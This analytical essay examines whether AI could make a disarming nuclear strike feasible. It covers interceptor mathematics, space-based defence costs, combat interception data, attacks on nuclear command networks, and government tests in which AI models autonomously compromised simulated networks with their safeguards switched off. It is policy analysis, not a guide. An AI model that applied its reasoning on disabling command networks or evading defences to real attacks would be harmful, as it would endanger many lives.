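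If AI raised the success rate of each interceptor to 90 percent, firing four at each warhead would give a 97 percent chance of stopping all 300, using 1,200 interceptors. Firing in two rounds would also reduce the number needed. At the present success rate of 55 percent, a defender could fire five interceptors at each warhead and then five more at each survivor. This would give the same 90 percent chance of stopping every warhead as firing ten at each, but would use only about 1,530 interceptors on average.

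An interceptor now costs about $70 million, so 3,000 would cost $210 billion. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the price to about $3 million by automating the design, software and electronics work, which would bring the total to $9 billion, excluding the silos. He would also put tens of small kill vehicles on each rocket, and thinks such a force could probably defeat a salvo of 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. His arithmetic would be right if the force's success rate were known and every shot were independent.

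### When every interceptor fails for the same reason

The formula assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others. But a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool all of them. If there is a 10 percent chance that the enemy has one that fools them all, the chance of a perfect defence can't exceed 90 percent, even with a million interceptors. With the 3,000 in the example above, it would fall from 90 percent to about 81 percent.

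American tests have not come close to ruling out such a decoy. The American Physical Society reports that when the tests have included decoys, these were deliberately much brighter or dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference. AI might even make shared failures more likely, because every kill vehicle would probably carry a copy of the same trained software, and an object that fooled one copy would fool them all. Engineers could use several kinds of sensor and software, at a higher cost, but the interceptors would still rely on the same few radars.

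If the defenders know they can't tell the warheads from the decoys, they can fire at everything. But if each of the 300 warheads came with nine convincing balloons, firing ten interceptors at each object would take 30,000 interceptors.

Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, co-wrote *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), which traces the American system's poor reliability to the Bush administration's decision to deploy it by 2004, before engineers had finished testing it. Most of the interceptors entered service before their design had passed a single intercept test. Grego later co-chaired the American Physical Society's study, which considers an attack by one or ten North Korean missiles and leaves out the larger Russian and Chinese arsenals. It concludes that American defences have a low capability even against North Korea and that this will probably still be true in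 15 years.

Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency rejected the conclusions of an earlier edition. The Pentagon's testing office says the system can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The disagreement is partly about how good North Korea's decoys would be, which nobody outside North Korea can know for certain.

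The study's 15-year forecast doesn't account for the possibility that AI will make research many times faster. If that happened, many of the design and reliability problems Grego describes might be solved quickly. Faster research would help less with unknown decoys, because the defender would still lack data on what the enemy had built.

### Why space-based interceptors come in thousands

An interceptor that reached a missile while its engines were still burning would avoid the decoy problem, because the missile would be very bright and would not yet have released its warheads. But the interceptor would have only two to four minutes to reach it. An interceptor launched from land, sea or air would usually have to start within about 500 kilometres of the collision, and most of Russia and China is much farther than that from anywhere the United States could put one.

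Satellites can pass over any country, but they can't stay there. In low orbit they circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so nearly all of them are out of reach when a missile takes off. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate how many a defender would need. In a simplified version of their model, the number of satellites is

S = n × A / (π(vt)²)

where n is the number of missiles launched together from one area, A the area of the Earth that the satellites pass over, v the interceptor's speed and t the time it has to reach the missile. That time is the missile's burn time minus the delay before the interceptor fires.

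If a Chinese solid-fuel missile burns for 190 seconds and the defender needs 30 seconds to detect it and fire, an interceptor flying at 4 kilometres per second can cover 640 kilometres before the missile's engines stop. To defend against launches anywhere between 43° north and 43° south, an area of about 350 million square kilometres, the defender would need about 270 satellites for each missile. China's silo field at Hami has 110 silos, so stopping a simultaneous launch from all of them would take about 30,000 satellites, with only one interceptor available for each missile.

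The number of satellites needed depends on the square of the time t, so small changes in t have a large effect. If China built missiles that burned for only 100 seconds, the same defence would need about 1,400 satellites per missile, or more than 150,000 for Hami. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that such a missile would be only 5 percent heavier than a slower-burning one.

AI could help the defender by shortening the delay. Cutting it from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of satellites needed by almost a third against the 190-second missile, and by more than half against the 100-second one. Stein and colleagues warn that a 15-second delay would leave people essentially no time to decide, and that the system might fire at a peaceful space launch. An enemy could also send up cheap unarmed rockets to make an automatic system use up its interceptors.

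### From Brilliant Pebbles to 100,000 interceptors

The best-known early design was Brilliant Pebbles, first proposed in 1987 as part of Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. Each "pebble" was to be a small interceptor with its own sensors and computer, housed in a protective "life jacket" that supplied power and information until the pebble fired. The first plan was for about 10,000 interceptors, and a later one was for 4,600. The government cancelled the programme in 1993.

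Pimpale proposes about 100,000 satellites. He assumes that stopping one missile takes 10,000, and multiplies by ten because a submarine could fire ten missiles in succession. His figure for one missile is high compared with the American Physical Society's estimate, which is at least 1,600 interceptors against one solid-fuel North Korean missile and about 16,000 against ten.

A submarine in the Arctic would be a harder target than a launcher in North Korea, because the defender would need about 40 percent more satellites to cover almost the whole Earth. A slow salvo would help the defender. If the submarine fired one missile a minute, as Pimpale suggests, the satellites would move about 460 kilometres between launches and new ones would come into range. But submarines can fire much faster. In 1991 a Soviet submarine launched all 16 of its missiles in under four minutes.

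Pimpale's cost estimate is more doubtful than his number of satellites. He allows $100,000 to build each of the 100,000 satellites and another $100,000 to launch it, for a total of $20 billion. This assumes that AI does nearly all the intellectual work and that launch prices fall to $100 per kilogram. SpaceX now charges about $4,200 per kilogram for a dedicated Falcon 9 launch, and Stein and colleagues assume a cost of $1.3 million per interceptor, which they call a best case. At those prices, building and launching 100,000 one-tonne satellites would cost about $550 billion. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so replacing them would cost another $110 billion a year.

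The satellites could also be attacked. China and Russia have both tested missiles that can destroy satellites, and a nuclear explosion in orbit could disable a large part of the constellation. Pimpale replies that an enemy reduced to a few scattered launchers couldn't organise such an attack. That is reasonable once the first strike has succeeded, but it doesn't cover the years before, when the enemy could see the defences being built and would still have its whole arsenal. Even a successful interception wouldn't always destroy the warhead. If the interceptor hit only the rocket, the warhead could fall short and explode in another country.

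### Golden Dome

The United States is trying to revive the idea. In January 2025 Trump ordered a national missile defence with space-based interceptors, later renamed Golden Dome. That May he put its cost at $175 billion and promised it would work before the end of his term. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) quotes him as saying it would mean "forever ending" the missile threat. Officials have since raised the estimate to $185 billion. In November 2025 the Space Force awarded the first contracts for prototype interceptors, without naming the companies.

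Independent estimates are much higher. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system with the capabilities in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors would account for about 70 percent of the acquisition cost. The office assumed 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten intercontinental missiles at once. To keep that many in orbit for 20 years, the government would have to buy about 30,000, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Golden Dome Could Require 7,800 Space Interceptors*. Each satellite would therefore cost more than $20 million, about a hundred times Pimpale's figure.

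Michael Guetlein, the general in charge of Golden Dome, says outside analysts reach such numbers by multiplying the cost of older systems. "That is not what Golden Dome is doing," he told Congress, as quoted in NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Tom Karako, a missile-defence expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, noted that the budget office's estimate rests on assumptions about the number and types of interceptors. He credited the office with admitting that it doesn't know what Golden Dome will cost, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Guetlein has also told Congress that space-based interceptors might not be in the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

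Guetlein's objection would be much stronger if AI ran the factories. SpaceX already has more than 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, which few people would have predicted from the satellite prices of the 1990s. However, an interceptor is harder to build because it needs a powerful rocket and a precise sensor. The most similar existing interceptor, the US Navy's SM-3 Block IIA, costs almost $30 million.

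Even the trillion-dollar version would not end nuclear deterrence. The Congressional Budget Office says it could not "fully counter a large attack" of the kind Russia or China might launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Not all supporters expect it to stop such an attack. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that missile defence gives leaders more time and more options in a crisis, which even a defence that lets some missiles through could do. A government planning a first strike would need a much more complete defence.

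### What interceptors have done in combat

Aschenbrenner's figure of 99 percent comes from Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, and it covers everything Iran launched. The American Physical Society counts about 170 slow drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles. About half the ballistic missiles failed on their own. Of the roughly 60 others, about ten hit their targets and perhaps another ten landed far from them. The society concludes that the defenders intercepted 60 to 80 percent of the ballistic missiles that reached them. Iran had also given advance warning, so Israel, the United States, France, Britain and Jordan had time to prepare.

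If a defence stopped 60 to 80 percent of the 64 warheads from one Russian submarine, between 13 and 26 would get through.

Later attacks don't suggest a much better interception rate. In October 2024 Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel with little warning, and roughly 30 landed on the Nevatim air base. Israel may have chosen to let some of them through, since its defences give priority to populated areas. In the 12-day war of June 2025, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles, and Israel's defence ministry claimed to have intercepted 86 percent of them. American forces reportedly used more than 150 THAAD interceptors, about a quarter of all those the United States had bought, which suggests that even a short war can deplete stocks that took years to build.

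Attackers can adapt quickly to missile defences. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Ukraine's interception rate against Russian ballistic missiles had fallen from 37 percent in August to 6 percent in September. Russia had apparently reprogrammed its existing missiles to dive steeply or swerve near the end of their flight, which helped them evade Ukraine's American-made Patriot interceptors.

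Israel's results are some evidence that a defence against intercontinental missiles would work, although the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that they are not. Some of the Israeli and American interceptors, the Arrow-3 and the SM-3, hit missiles above the atmosphere, which showed that a kill vehicle can find and strike a target in space in wartime. In a 2020 test, the US Navy also used an SM-3 to destroy a target with an intercontinental missile's range, although under very favourable conditions.

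But much of Israel's record against Iranian missiles doesn't apply to defence against intercontinental nuclear missiles. The Iranian missiles travelled about 1,000 kilometres at around 3 kilometres per second, while an intercontinental warhead travels 10,000 kilometres or more at over 7 kilometres per second. Most of the interceptors Israel uses work inside the atmosphere, where air resistance separates decoy balloons from warheads. Israel is also small enough for a few batteries to cover, whereas a similar defence of the United States would need batteries around every city. And the ten missiles that hit their targets in April 2024 did little damage because they carried conventional explosives and were aimed mostly at air bases.

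### Ways around a missile defence

A state that lost confidence in its missiles could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways, and each would require a different defence.

Russia's Avangard is a glider that rides into space on a rocket, then returns to the upper atmosphere and manoeuvres on its way to the target. It flies too low for interceptors that work only in space, and its path is hard to predict. The United States is developing tracking satellites and a special interceptor for such weapons. Space-based interceptors could also attack the rocket before it released the glider. Gliders are also heavy. Russia's new Sarmat missile can carry 16 ordinary warheads but only three Avangards, so Pimpale expects few gliders in a retaliatory strike.

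Sarmat may also be able to fly over the South Pole, avoiding radars and interceptors that mostly face north. Cruise missiles stay low, where the curve of the Earth hides them from ground radar until they are close. Most are slow enough for fighter aircraft to shoot down if the defender can detect them. Russia's nuclear-powered Burevestnik could in theory fly for days and approach from any direction. A state could also fire short-range missiles from a ship near the enemy's coast, leaving the defender very little time to respond.

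The Poseidon torpedo travels entirely underwater. It is about 24 metres long, runs on a nuclear reactor and carries a nuclear warhead. Russia claims it can travel at up to 100 knots. It would explode near a coastal city and flood it with radioactive water. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had tested one under nuclear power for the first time, but outsiders have confirmed little about its performance.

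Pimpale considers Poseidon the least credible of these threats. It can reach only coastal targets, and a first strike should destroy most of the submarines that carry it. He thinks a defender could protect valuable cities with sonar and ordinary torpedoes. The sonar is more convincing than the torpedoes, because anything moving through water at 100 knots would be very loud. Ordinary torpedoes travel at roughly half that speed, so they would have to intercept a Poseidon from the front. A Poseidon could also approach slowly and quietly. At 20 knots, it would take about a week to travel 6,000 kilometres. That is far too slow for a surprise attack, but the delay would not matter for retaliation.

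Russia might also place Poseidons on the seabed in peacetime. An attacker would then have to find every one before striking, and a weapon lying still with its reactor off would make almost no sound for passive sonar to detect.

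## Blocking the order to retaliate

A missile that survives a first strike does no harm if its crew never receives an order to fire. An attacker who could disable a rival's nuclear command network might therefore prevent retaliation without finding every submarine or intercepting every warhead.

### What the network does

In peacetime, leaders use a nuclear command network to monitor the state of their own forces and the enemy's, and military staff use it to update war plans. During an attack, it has to show leaders what is coming, let them consult and decide, and carry their order to the crews. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American network has more than 150 systems, including infrared satellites, radars, detectors for nuclear explosions, command posts and radio links. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute puts the number at more than 250, so the total evidently depends on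 what counts as a system.

Governments expect some of this equipment to fail in a war, so they send the same order by several routes. Winter-Levy says these routes use different frequencies and software, and that some may not use digital technology at all. Malware can't infect a radio that runs no software. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of blocking each of five independent channels would have about a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of blocking all five. If all five ran the same flawed program, that chance could be close to 90 percent.

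Old equipment offers some protection too. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that sends orders to nuclear forces. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how the United States is now modernising its network. Newer software is easier to repair but probably also more familiar to an attacker.

The network relies on depth and movement to survive bombs. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, which Lalwani says is deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Other command posts are aircraft, which ground radar can't detect beyond the horizon. Winter-Levy thinks AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts or disable warning satellites, but deep bunkers don't rely on being hidden. However, a bunker's antennas and cables are more exposed than the people inside, who can't send an order without them.

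Missile submarines are the hardest to send orders to, because seawater blocks most radio signals. Navies use very low frequencies, which carry little data and penetrate perhaps 20 metres of water, so a submerged submarine usually listens through an antenna that floats or trails near the surface. The United States also has aircraft that can transmit to submarines through a wire several kilometres long if the stations on land are destroyed.

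### Launch on warning and false alarms

A country under surprise missile attack may be able to retaliate before the missiles land. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Suppose the defender's officers need ten minutes to confirm the attack, the leader needs five to decide and the crews need five to fire. The defender's missiles would leave their silos with ten minutes to spare. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) lists this chance to retaliate among the main reasons a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, since no attacker can be sure of destroying the missiles in their silos before they launch.

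An attacker could use faster weapons, such as missiles fired from submarines near the defender's coast, or try to slow the defender's warning and decision-making.

Launch on warning also makes accidental war more likely, because leaders have to act on what their sensors show. In November 1979, American screens showed a huge Soviet attack after a training exercise was fed into the live warning computers. A faulty chip caused more false missile warnings the following June. In September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system reported a handful of American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* calls the Oko incident the most prominent public case of a machine error nearly causing nuclear war. In 1995, a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alert that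 reached President Boris Yeltsin.

Petrov was right to be suspicious. If a warning system raised one serious false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack was one in 1,000 each year, about 99 percent of its alarms would be false. AI might distinguish real launches from false alarms better than older software, but engineers would have to train it mostly on simulated attacks. Officers might also trust it too much. An officer who had seen the system perform well for years could easily report a false alarm as a real attack.

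In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) urges nuclear states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. Doing so would reduce the danger from false alarms but make silos an easier target. The United States can accept that risk more readily than China because more than half of deployed US warheads are at sea.

China may be moving the other way. The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies. According to *Beijing Sounds the Alarm*, Al Bayan's Arabic-language summary of the review, some researchers expect American AI to cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. They fear that Beijing would then have to launch on warning or risk losing its arsenal.

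### How quickly AI has improved at cyber attack

Cyber attack is the possible AI threat to nuclear arsenals in which researchers have measured the most progress. The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to take over without human help.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success, in April 2026, on The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small and weakly defended company network. A full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*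 reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment.

The hardest range so far came in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with much stronger security, whose designers had not deliberately left any way to break in.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete successes |
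|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or increasing about threefold each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or about a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and the longest tasks in the set, at 12 hours, were too short to measure them properly.

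OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own model in *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In tests run by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI was judging its own product, but AISI's result three months later independently supports this conclusion.

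The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, presumably for the fastest run. At $168 each, 1,000 attempts would cost a government $168,000, and it could have AI look for flaws in every part of a rival's network at once.

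### What the ranges leave out

None of these networks had people defending it. The Last Ones did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no human or AI responded to intrusions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in setting up the range gave them a better starting position than it intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. But AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models would probably do better with larger budgets or human guidance.

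Zero Energy's lack of defenders matters less than the differences between a company's network and a classified military one. The models began Zero Energy already connected to the network, while nuclear states try to keep their most important systems off the internet. A model can practise on copies of browsers and common operating systems as often as it likes, but nobody outside Russia can download the software of Russia's nuclear command network. The goal in Zero Energy was also narrow, to gain control of one part of the network. An attacker trying to prevent retaliation would have to silence many different systems at a chosen minute and keep them silent.

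Isolation doesn't make a network safe, however. The Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a tenth of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, by outside estimates, even though the plant's control computers had no internet connection. That was a serious setback for Iran, but disabling a tenth of a nuclear command network would hardly affect retaliation.

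### Staying inside a nuclear network

Winter-Levy names three difficulties for a state that wants to disable a rival's command network by cyber attack: the network is strongly defended, the attack might be discovered, and it cannot be tested on the real target.

Nuclear command systems are probably among a state's best-protected networks, and defenders can use AI too. With full access to the code and the machines, they can search their own software for flaws before an enemy does. The British government is already testing advanced models for defending its own networks, as *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes. Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. One clear handicap for defenders of a nuclear network is that their engineers can't install a repair until they are sure it won't block a genuine order.

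An attacker would probably need to break in long before a war and remain inside. If the defender had a 5 percent chance of finding the intruder each month, the chance of staying hidden for two years would be 0.95²⁴, or about 29 percent. If discovered, the attacker would lose its access, and the victim might take the intrusion for the start of a disarming strike. The intrusion could also meet Russia's conditions for nuclear use.

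An attacker can't test its malware on the enemy's real nuclear command network, because the enemy might mistake the test for the start of a war. It would have to use a model built from whatever its spies had learned, and its leaders would have to decide whether to trust the result. Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same type as Iran's, but a copy of another state's nuclear command network would be much harder to obtain.

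AI weakens the testing objection somewhat. Ordinary malware follows a plan, so an error in the rehearsal can ruin it, while a capable model can adapt to what it finds. The models in Zero Energy worked out their own routes through a network they had never seen, and GPT-6.2 Astra did it the first time AISI used the range. But they experimented for hours with nobody watching. A model improvising after the missiles were in flight would have only minutes, and experimenting earlier would give the defenders more chances to notice.

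### Retaliation without orders from the capital

Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders and communications. Each British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each missile submarine, who keeps it locked on board. If the commander loses contact with Britain and concludes, after a series of checks, that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter. In it, the prime minister may tell him to retaliate, not to retaliate, or to use his own judgement. The crew can fire without a code from London.

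An attacker can't intercept or corrupt an order that is already on the submarine in a sealed envelope. It also can't know whether the order is to retaliate, unless the prime minister reveals it, so attacking would be a gamble. An attack that cut off Britain's communications without destroying the country would create a further danger, because a commander who heard nothing for long enough might wrongly conclude that Britain had been destroyed.

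The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as "Dead Hand". Accounts of it disagree, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes doubts about whether it was ever fully deployed. The usual description has these steps:

1. Leaders activate the system during a crisis.
2. If a command centre outside Moscow loses contact with the Kremlin, the system checks for signs of nuclear explosions.
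3. If it finds them, it tries to reach the General Staff.
4. If nobody answers, authority to launch passes to local commanders.
5. Rockets fly over the country and broadcast the order to fire.

*Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an Atlantic article reprinted by Reader Supported News, describes the early steps and the mechanism, which it presents as too simple to be much of an algorithm. Winter-Levy describes Perimeter as automatic, but in most accounts people still make the final decision. Russia has reportedly kept the system in service.

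By these accounts, a cyber attack alone would not trigger Perimeter, because it would cause no explosions. But a nuclear first strike would, so an attacker launching one would have to disable Perimeter as well as the ordinary network. Perimeter's command rockets make it harder to disable, because they could replace ground stations destroyed in the attack.

Other states may copy the idea of automatic retaliation. North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". Some American analysts want an AI-enabled version for the United States. Such systems deter an attack on the leadership, but they also leave fewer people in a position to recognise a false alarm.

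### What a short delay could do

A cyber attack that couldn't stop retaliation might still delay it. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a delay could give the attacker time to track submarines and mobile launchers.

The attacker would benefit most against missiles in silos. In the earlier example, the defender's missiles launched ten minutes before the warheads arrived, so a delay of 11 minutes would leave the missiles still in their silos at impact.

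Mobile launchers would also be easier to destroy, because crews who didn't receive the warning would stay in their garrisons. An attacker would need about eight warheads for each launcher that had been driving for ten minutes, but only one for a launcher that had not moved.

Briefly delaying the order to retaliate does little against submarines at sea, because they can wait days before firing. Even 1,000 underwater drones would need days to find them, and the attacker would have to keep the submarines cut off for all that time. Delay might still help the attacker's missile defences, because submarines that received their orders at different times would fire separately instead of in a single large salvo.

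The malware attack would be difficult to time. If links failed across the network before the attacker launched its missiles, the failure would warn the defender, which could scatter its launchers and put its crews on alert. If the attacker waited until its missiles were in flight, the malware would have to work within minutes on a network where nobody had ever tried it.

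## Whether an AI lead can outrun countermeasures

Nearly every method of disarming a nuclear rival has a countermeasure, so the scenarios depend heavily on timing. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is how quickly, in calendar months or years, AI progress becomes a military advantage compared with how quickly the threatened states adapt. If they adapt more slowly, there is a window of vulnerability in which their arsenals face a new threat before they have a countermeasure. This could happen because AI is advancing very fast or because a government is slow to respond.

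Suppose the leading state takes a time A to turn a breakthrough into working forces. Its rival takes a time V to notice and then a time R to put a countermeasure in place. The window lasts for

V + R − A

and never opens if the result is negative. If the leader spends four years building interceptors, while its rival notices after one year and needs two more to respond, the countermeasure is ready a year early. But if the leader needs only six months to write software that finds mobile launchers in its existing satellite images, and the rival takes two years to find out and one to respond, the window lasts two and a half years.

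### Pimpale's cost argument

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that deterrence has survived for economic reasons. A disarming strike has to do several things at once, such as find every submarine and intercept any missiles that survive. He thinks none of these is physically impossible, but doing them all has always cost far more than building and hiding extra missiles.

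The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the ratio is ten. He then supposes that AI automates most of the leader's design, integration and production work. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would be one tenth, and the rival would spend more on each additional missile than the leader would spend to stop it.

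He applies the same reasoning to silos, which could cost the rival more than the leader pays for the weapons that defeat them. Earlier arms races ended in treaties, he says, because both sides found them too expensive. A leader whose costs kept falling would have much less reason to stop.

The illustration assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. More generally, the ratio is

k × w × I / M

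where k is the number of interceptors fired at each warhead, w the number of warheads on each missile, I the price of an interceptor and M the price of a missile. At today's success rate, a near-perfect defence against 300 warheads needs about ten interceptors for each. Even at $100,000 apiece, that brings the ratio back up to one for a single-warhead missile and four for a missile with four warheads. If AI improved the interceptors so much that four shots were enough, the ratios would be 0.4 and 1.6. Nine convincing balloons with each warhead would multiply all these figures by ten. Extra warheads and balloons would cost the rival something, but much less than extra missiles.

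Striking first would help the leader's defence, because its interceptors would then face only the missiles that survived. If the strike destroyed nine in ten, the leader could buy a tenth as many interceptors, although it would also have to pay for the weapons used in the strike.

Pimpale's more detailed estimates are also less favourable than his illustration. The $3 million interceptor he forecasts in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* would also need a silo, which costs about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials that AI would do little to make cheaper. Ten interceptors in ten silos would therefore cost $240 million, and the defence would cost less than the attack only if each of the rival's warheads cost more than that. He suggests sharing launch sites to save money. If each rocket carried 20 kill vehicles and its price did not rise, ten shots would cost $12 million.

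A rich state can also afford an unfavourable cost ratio. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, so the United States could pay ten dollars for each of Russia's and still spend a smaller share of its income. But North Korea suggests that cost is not the only obstacle. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, yet American defences still have little ability to stop its missiles. This isn't conclusive, because Washington has never spent everything it could on the problem, but uncertainty about North Korea's decoys would remain a problem at almost any budget.

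### The evidence from aerospace companies

Pimpale cites the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much AI could save. The companies devoted 28 to 48 percent of their spending to research and development, and 21 to 22 percent to administration and sales, including finance, legal work and compliance. The remaining 31 to 51 percent covered the direct costs of what they sold, such as materials, assembly and launch operations.

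If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still pay the direct costs, so their products would be two to three times cheaper. For an interceptor to become 100 times cheaper, as Pimpale's does, the direct costs would also have to fall by 97 or 98 percent. Even the tenfold saving he forecasts for military hardware in general would require them to fall by 68 to 80 percent.

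Some of that reduction is plausible. Direct costs include engineers' salaries, and the price of a purchased component includes its supplier's research. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. The supplier must recover its research and qualification testing costs from few sales, so mass production would lower the price with or without AI. But both companies are developing larger rockets, so research is probably a larger share of their spending than it would be for a weapon already in mass production.

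The argument also depends on the rival's costs staying the same. If AI made missiles and interceptors cheaper by the same proportion, the cost ratio would remain at ten. The leader benefits only while its rival can't develop, buy or steal comparable AI.

Pimpale estimates that breaking out of mutual deterrence would take two to five years. The lower end is hard to reconcile with his estimate that the missile defences, which he says make the whole plan viable, would take three to five years to build. He wants 100,000 interceptors in orbit. SpaceX took about seven years to build a network of 10,000 Starlink satellites, so launching 100,000 interceptors in four years would mean working 17.5 times as fast.

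He acknowledges that production is the main technical uncertainty. AI could probably design a cheap interceptor, but making hundreds of thousands to a consistent standard depends on skills that factory workers and engineers have mostly not written down.

### A century of undersea research in ten years

In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040, sensing technology would have made a century's progress, and the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. The technology would be 50 years beyond the level planners had expected for the year that submarine retires.

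Nuclear weapons programmes do have long schedules. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory preprint, reports that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The class is due to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. The preprint argues that defence planning has relied on weapons programmes and science advancing in step, and that AI will end this. Jason Pruet worked on both papers, so they are not independent.

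Generous and colleagues support this with forecasts that an analyst might reasonably have made in the 2010s. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of protein structure would have reached their present accuracy in the 2070s. An AI weather model runs up to 45,000 times as fast as conventional simulations, a speedup that faster chips alone would not have achieved until about 2045.

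Both were major advances that few people expected, but in both fields the AI could learn from enormous archives of past measurements. No navy has a comparable archive for a rival's quietest submarines, so these examples are weaker evidence about undersea sensing than about fields with plenty of data.

Pruet and colleagues offer the tenfold figure as an illustration, not a forecast. They say that AI's effect on science has rarely been measured and that there is no sound way to project it. In their example, the sensors also improve while the submarine stays the same. If AI accelerated undersea research in general, it would also help engineers develop quieter machinery and better decoys, some of which navies could fit to submarines already in service. A century of research also would not change how strongly seawater absorbs radio waves.

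### Testing and construction

Amdahl's law limits how much time AI could save on a large military project. Suppose a network of undersea sensors would normally take ten years, with six years of analysis, design and programming and four years of construction and sea trials. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the network would still take 4.6 years, and even infinitely fast AI could not bring the total below four.

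Robots could reduce the time further. If they also made construction and trials four times faster, the network would be ready in 1.6 years. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both predict automated factories that might make this possible, but Pimpale's forecast deliberately assumes no progress in robotics.

Testing may be the hardest step to speed up. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than 1 percent of the time, engineers need about 300 consecutive successes, because a system that fails 1 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The United States has carried out 20 intercept tests of its homeland missile defence since 1999. At one test a week, 300 would take nearly six years and be hard for rivals to miss. Simulations are faster, but their accuracy is limited by what the leader knows about the rival's decoys, submarines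 and tactics.

Armed forces also take time to absorb new technology. Officers have to rewrite plans, train crews and rehearse an operation with thousands of steps. Winter-Levy expects these delays to persist even if the technology changes overnight. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it.

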